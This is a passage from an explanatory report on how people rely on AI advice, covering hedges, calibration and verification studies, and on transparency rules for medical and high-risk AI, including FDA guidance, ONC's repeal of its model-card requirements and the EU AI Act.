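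The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The phrases could only make people more careful, which helped because the AI was wrong so often. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, hedges made people about 3 percentage points less accurate when the AI was right and about 8 points more accurate when it was wrong. If the same effects held for a better system, random hedges would reduce overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. Participants also became less willing to use the system again. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

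The exact wording of an answer also affects how much users rely on it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people would accept a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's". They relied on "I'm pretty sure" 52% of the time, "I'm fairly sure" 68% and "I'm pretty confident" 84%. A developer who used those three phrases interchangeably would change users' behaviour without meaning to.

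### Whether the stated confidence is accurate

Hedges can separate good answers from bad ones only if they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Researchers call a system calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Suppose an assistant answers 100 medical questions and attaches a percentage to each answer:

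| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0), or 6 percentage points. A user who believed the 90% figure would expect 6 wrong answers out of 60 but get 12.

Confidence has to be calibrated, but it also has to discriminate, meaning that right answers should tend to receive higher figures than wrong ones. A second assistant could also get 72 of the 100 questions right and state a confidence of 72% every time. Its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence figures wouldn't help users find the 28 wrong answers. Researchers measure discrimination with the AUC.

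Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both measures to compare models with their users. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see. They showed people the answer with the model's usual explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The 301 participants in their two main experiments each judged 40 answers from one of three models, all now old.

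The models' internal probabilities distinguished their correct answers from their incorrect ones with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. The default explanations conveyed little of this information to readers, whose AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.60, a little better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Long explanations made this worse. In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People adjusted their confidence to the phrase, as intended. But they were also more confident after reading a long explanation than a short one, though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long answer about a drug dose could easily reassure a doctor in the same way.

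Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, and found that people's calibration and discrimination both improved. This was a simulation using answers they had already collected, and the matching did not make participants' own answers more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct an answer they doubted. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A doctor who knows the field, or can call a pharmacist, might benefit more from the same warning.

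These results show that a signal existed inside older models, but not that a current assistant will put it into words accurately when someone asks how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking a model to state its confidence gave less accurate results than reading its probabilities directly.

The 2026 mental health study provides a limited check on newer models. Flathers and colleagues collected free-text advice from the models and also had 29 of them rate how suitable each treatment on a long list would be as a first choice for the same cases, from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (excellent). Between 3% and 14% of each model's recommendations were treatments it had rated below zero. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share.

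Most of the apparent contradictions the researchers examined between the models' advice and their ratings can be reconciled. Two antipsychotic drugs, for example, received slightly negative ratings as a first treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but 291 of the 293 answers that mentioned them presented them as an addition when other treatment had not worked well enough. The advice and the ratings therefore agree better than the raw percentages suggest, although a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Flathers and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers because experts disagree about many of the treatments, so their study can't show whether a model's confidence was justified.

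An assistant also can't reliably describe limits that no one has measured. A model might generate a plausible warning that it is less reliable for patients just out of surgery. Unless someone has tested it on such patients, the warning is a guess, and a doctor reading it can't tell it from a test result.

### When an organisation stands behind the assistant

A hospital may offer patients the same kind of model under its own name and logo. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research relevant to such assistants, which they define as ones that users reasonably take to provide information on an organisation's behalf. They distinguish between whether users suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Experiments often conflate these. A disclaimer mainly addresses whether users suspect an error. In one experiment the review describes, a message discrediting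 AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

The review found that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to introduce, had the weakest and most mixed effects. Blanchard and colleagues think specific warnings about where a system fails are more promising. They rely partly on the experiment with hotel reviews, satellite images and birds, but they report an improvement in all three tasks, which overstates its results. Few studies have directly tested assistants backed by an organisation, so most of the evidence comes from quizzes, search tasks and simulated advice.

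Organisations can also undermine their own warnings, as Tesla did with its product names. If a hospital advertises its assistant as reliable, patients may assume that someone has already checked the answers. A correct statement elsewhere may not protect the organisation either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the right information was on another part of its website.

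Most disclaimers ask users to verify the answer, but whether they do seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others never checked, depending largely on how much they had trusted chatbots beforehand. A warm, friendly chatbot style, which a hospital might choose to put patients at ease, also led people to agree more often with wrong answers.

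Users also need an easy way to check answers. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that links to sources can reduce reliance on wrong answers by making them easier to verify, whereas explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. But links help only if users open them. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had used the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the answers, but they clicked on a link for only about one-third. One participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

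## Legal duties and the dispute over who reads the disclosure

Regulators can't make anyone read the software descriptions they require from companies. In October 2026 the US government abolished detailed disclosure requirements for medical AI, partly because it believed clinicians rarely opened the disclosures.

The rules that cover a product determine what a US hospital can find out about it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device and publishes summaries of the devices it allows onto the market. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees the certification of electronic health records. ONC's rules made information available inside the records software, where many hospitals run their sepsis alerts and other risk scores.

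### What device regulators ask for

In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint guiding principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. By transparency they mean how clearly the relevant people receive appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, where available, its logic. The principles answer six questions:

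| Question | The regulators' answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| Who needs the information? | Users, patients, and people who make decisions about the device, such as administrators |
| Why? | To weigh risks and benefits, use the device safely, and notice errors or declining performance |
| What do they need? | Purpose, users and patients, place in the clinical workflow, performance, known biases and other limitations |
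| Where should it appear? | Anywhere users interact with the product, including the screen, alerts, training and printed labelling |
| When? | When they need it, for example before a purchase, at a risky step in the work or after an update |
| How? | In language and detail suited to the reader, after design work with the people who will use the device |

Administrators therefore count as readers alongside clinicians. But the principles are not binding, so a manufacturer that ignores them breaks no law.

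Manufacturers have published little of this in the FDA's device summaries. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries, from the earliest AI devices to those of December 2024, on 17 kinds of information. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Of the summaries, 46.9% reported no clinical study and 51.6% gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after 2021, when the same three regulators issued an earlier set of principles on good practice in machine learning.

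The study covers only six months after the 2024 principles, too little time to show whether they worked. The manual that comes with a device may also contain more than the public summary. That helps a doctor who already has the product, but not a hospital comparing several products before it signs a contract.

### Software that avoids device regulation

Many decision support tools have no FDA summary because the law doesn't treat them as devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

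1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or supports their decisions about these.
4. It lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

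Under the fourth condition, a company can avoid device regulation partly by disclosing more. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026, the FDA says the company should describe in plain language the software's purpose, users and patients, the information it needs, how the algorithm works, and the data and testing behind it. A doctor should also be able to see which facts about a patient led to a recommendation and whether any information was missing.

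A program could qualify for the exemption if it recommends a blood thinner based on a patient's age, kidney function and medicines, and shows the guideline it followed. A program that finds blood clots on a scan could not qualify, however clearly it showed the basis for its results, because it analyses images.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that offered one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. In the revised guidance, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Software for urgent decisions is harder to exempt. In 2022 the agency reasoned that clinicians who must act immediately have no time to review the basis for a recommendation, and it gave a sepsis alarm as an example of a device.

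The condition concerns what the software lets a doctor do, and the company doesn't have to show that doctors do it. Even a doctor who looks may miss the problem, since heatmaps did not significantly help clinicians working with deliberately biased models.

Language models make this condition harder to apply because they can write a convincing rationale that played no part in producing the answer. The FDA has not settled its approach. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and possible benefits of generative AI for patients (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

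### The 31 source attributes

ONC's requirements applied to predictive tools that came with certified records software, whether or not the tools were medical devices. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so most have it. According to the HHS announcement reproduced in Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software.

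The requirements came from a rule known as HTI-1, which ONC published in January 2024. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to provide 31 items of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. *Decision support interventions*, ONC's guide to this part of the certification programme, sets them out in nine groups:

| Group | Items | Content |
|---|---|---|
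| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding, what the tool produces, and whether that is a prediction, a recommendation or something else |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool informs, augments or replaces clinical decisions |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, situations and populations to avoid, and known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data, how representative they were, whether the tool uses characteristics such as race or age, and how relevant the data are to the intended setting |
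| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the tool was tested outside its original data, by whom, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in the original and in outside data, and studies of patients' outcomes |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How validity and fairness are monitored, and results in local data |
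| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance |

The descriptions had to be complete, current and in plain language. Developers also had to analyse each tool's risks, including risks to safety, fairness and privacy, and take steps to reduce them. They had to control how they acquired and used data.

The list covers all three subjects a user needs to know about, but a developer could comply without providing much evidence. For 11 of the 31 items, the software could indicate that the information was not available. These included all four items on external validation, as well as the items on validity and fairness in outside data, studies of patients' outcomes, and results in local data. A hospital could therefore receive a compliant description of a sepsis model that nobody had tested outside the developer's own data, though the description would show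 that the evidence was missing.

ONC also didn't specify how developers should measure validity. A developer could report the AUC and leave out the positive predictive value.

Software developers did not have to give access to anyone beyond "a limited set of identified users", so a hospital could have limited access to its AI committee. Those users could also edit the attributes and add new ones, such as how many alerts had been correct on a particular ward. If a hospital bought a tool from another company, its records software had to have room for the attributes, but the software's developer did not have to fill them in.

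### How ONC removed the requirement

In December 2025, less than a year after the source attributes became available, ONC proposed to abolish them. The fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes ONC's plan to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the requirements for AI "model cards", ONC's name for the source attributes.

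The final rule, known as HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC had significantly scaled back its plans. The rule removed only 14 criteria and left 39 unchanged, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). But ONC still abolished the source attributes and the risk management requirements. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

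Politics had some part in this. When ONC adopted the attributes, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and told agencies to review actions taken under the AI order. ONC said removing the attributes would comply with this instruction, although it acknowledged that it had first proposed them more than six months before Biden issued the AI order.

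Its practical argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Clinicians rarely opened the cards.
2. Cards that nobody opens bring no benefit.
3. Producing them was a large burden on developers and discouraged investment.
4. Other federal rules already deal with the safety of algorithms.

Most of the public comments on this change opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary critical of the decision. Commenters mainly disputed the assumption that clinicians were the readers who mattered.

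### Whether anyone used the cards

Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes while treating patients. In its proposal, ONC added that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed one.

The lack of public figures is weak evidence that nobody opened the attributes, because the requirement did not oblige developers to count how often users opened them. The account of clinicians' habits also came from companies that wanted to be rid of the work, but it is plausible, and Nonalgorithmic agrees that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside.

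The commenters' main reply was that the disclosure's real readers are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Suppose none of a hospital's 800 doctors ever opens the card for a new sepsis model, but two members of its AI committee read it before the purchase and see that it lists no external validation. They arrange a test on the hospital's own records, discover that most alerts after surgery are false, and turn the alerts off on the surgical wards. Counting how many doctors opened the card would miss its effect on the alerts they saw.

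When HHS announced the requirement, it promised that "clinical users" would be able to get a consistent set of information about the algorithms behind their decisions, which encouraged people to judge the cards by clinicians' use of them. But the regulation itself specified a limited set of identified users, which suited a committee better than clinicians in general.

The commenters' reply explains how the cards could have helped but gives no evidence that they did. ONC had administrators in mind as well as clinicians. It said it had no public evidence that the requirements had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. Nonalgorithmic argues that a committee could use the attributes to question a vendor before a purchase and hold it to its promises afterwards, but gives no example of a hospital that did so.

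ONC originally estimated that the disclosures could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose more sensitive models. That estimate was open to question from the start, since a more sensitive model can also raise more false alerts. By late 2025, ONC had concluded that the expected benefits were not appearing. But one year was a short time to judge by. Hospitals don't replace their software every year, and researchers would have needed time to collect and publish results.

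Cards could also do some good even if nobody reads them. A developer who has to enter "not available" under external validation, where customers and competitors might see it, has a reason to do the validation. ONC could not have detected this effect by counting how many people opened the cards, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### Who bears the cost

HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. According to Pennic, this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, starting in 2027, at a 7% discount rate. Dividing the annual saving by the discount rate gives a similar figure, about $1.54 billion. But the total covers 14 abolished criteria and seven revised ones, most of them unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show how much the source attributes cost.

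Part of the burden came from a separate requirement that certified software support predictive tools using any item in a standard set of health data, including a patient's type of phone number. Developers complained that this was expensive and of doubtful value, and ONC proposed a shorter list. It could have shortened the list and kept the attributes.

Developers' complaint about unequal treatment was stronger. Companies that sold certified records software had to disclose the attributes, while other technology companies with similar AI products did not. ONC conceded that it lacked the legal power to treat them all alike. Removing the requirement makes the rules more equal, but a hospital now has no federal right to this information from either kind of company. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health records software, said it was "pleased" that ONC had adopted several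 of its recommendations, but did not mention the attributes.

Some of the work will move to hospitals. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, ask for them again with every update, and monitor the software themselves. A large academic hospital with lawyers and data scientists may be able to do this, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

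If 500 hospitals each spent 20 hours getting the same information from the same vendor, they would use 10,000 hours to obtain a document that the vendor could write once. The vendor would also have to answer 500 slightly different questionnaires, which would reduce what it saves by not writing the document. Hospitals could avoid some of this duplication by agreeing on one of the voluntary labels, such as CHAI's or Duke's. Many would welcome help. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported, four months before the final rule, that healthcare organisations had asked HHS for support with AI governance and with evaluating tools.

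### Whether other rules cover safety

Lastly, ONC argued that algorithm safety should be left to the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Critics answer that many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's review. Nonalgorithmic argues that the discrimination rule is the only federal protection left for those tools. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) had described the model card requirements as narrow, but among the only federal transparency safeguards for healthcare AI.

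The discrimination rule requires hospitals and other healthcare providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. To do this, a hospital has to know what goes into each tool, which was one of the 31 attributes. The hospital still has this duty but loses a convenient source of that information. The rule also doesn't help with errors unrelated to discrimination, such as false alerts after surgery.

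The two agencies' positions are also hard to reconcile. The FDA exempts some software from device regulation because clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, while ONC removed the attributes partly because most clinicians lack the time or background to engage with them. These views don't strictly contradict each other, since checking one recommendation against a guideline takes less time than reading 31 items about a model. A company that wants the exemption still has to explain its software. But if clinicians are too busy to use background information, regulators should be cautious about relying on them to catch the software's mistakes.

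Some problems are found only when someone checks a system in use. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of a Medicare pilot in six states, where AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. Officials sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%, which means reviewers approved 58% of the requests the AI had not.

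These figures don't prove that the AI was wrong 58% of the time, because a system that approves only the obvious cases will leave reviewers many others to approve. But nobody could have predicted the figures from a description of the training data, so they are at least as strong an argument for monitoring as for labels.

### Whether disclosure shifts the blame to users

Some people also object that disclosure can move responsibility from the company that built a system to the person using it. Suppose a label states that nobody has tested a sepsis model on surgical patients. A doctor who has never seen the label takes the absence of an alert to mean that her surgical patient doesn't have sepsis, and the patient dies. The developer can then point to the warning. The court-ordered cautions about COMPAS similarly made judges responsible for discounting a score they had no means of checking.

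This objection is stronger if clinicians seldom read disclosures, because a warning can protect the developer in court without protecting a patient. That suggests developers should have to put serious warnings where the doctor will see them or block the use altogether, not that they should keep quiet about limits.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how information about AI errors affects blame. They asked 1,334 US adults, acting as mock jurors, to judge a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer. Participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI, that an AI system had also missed the problem, or that the AI had found it. Some of those who read about AI also learned how often the system was wrong.

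In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided against the radiologist when there was no AI. When the AI had found the bleed, 73% did so, but this fell to 49% among those who also learned how often the AI's positive findings were false (the false discovery rate, or 1 minus the positive predictive value). When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided against the radiologist, compared with 34% of those who learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it found nothing. They may have inferred from such a rare miss that the bleed was hard to see. Error rates made less difference in the lung cancer case.

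Disclosure therefore protected the user in this experiment, at least in one of the two cases. The result also matters for overreliance, because a doctor who expects to be blamed for dismissing a correct alert has a reason to follow every alert, including the false ones. She has less reason to do so if a jury would hear that 70% of the alerts on her ward are false.

But Bernstein and colleagues gave the error rates to jurors, not to the radiologist before the decision. They also did not test a case in which a doctor followed wrong advice despite a specific warning, which is where a disclosure seems most likely to count against the doctor. Participants read short descriptions on their own, whereas a real jury hears lawyers and expert witnesses and then discusses the case.

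### The European Union's division of duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives duties to both the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Three of its articles deal with what people need to know in order to use a "high-risk" AI system:

- Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. These must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people.
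- Article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it may present a risk, inform the provider and suspend its use.

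The Act is clearer than ONC's rules about who the reader is. The provider writes its instructions for the deploying organisation, which must then make sure that the people overseeing the system are competent to do so. A bank could not defend itself by saying that the instructions were available if its loan officers had not been trained to use them. The deployer must also give its overseers authority, because knowing that a score is unreliable is of little use to a loan officer who isn't allowed to override it.

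A system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is by having a use that the Act lists, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, though not detecting financial fraud. The Act also lists employment uses, so the duties apply to software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or helps decide on promotions and dismissals. Medical AI mostly qualifies in the second way. It counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale.

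In credit and hiring, the person affected is usually not the user. An applicant ranked last by software never sees the instructions the recruiter received. Article 26 therefore also requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers before using a high-risk system at work. An applicant learns from this notice that AI is being used, but not how often the software is wrong.

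None of these three articles applies to high-risk systems yet. The original dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. An amendment in 2026 postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

EU device law already requires manufacturers to give hospitals instructions that cover a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks. The AI Act will mainly add a duty on the hospital itself to choose competent people to oversee the system and to support them in that work.
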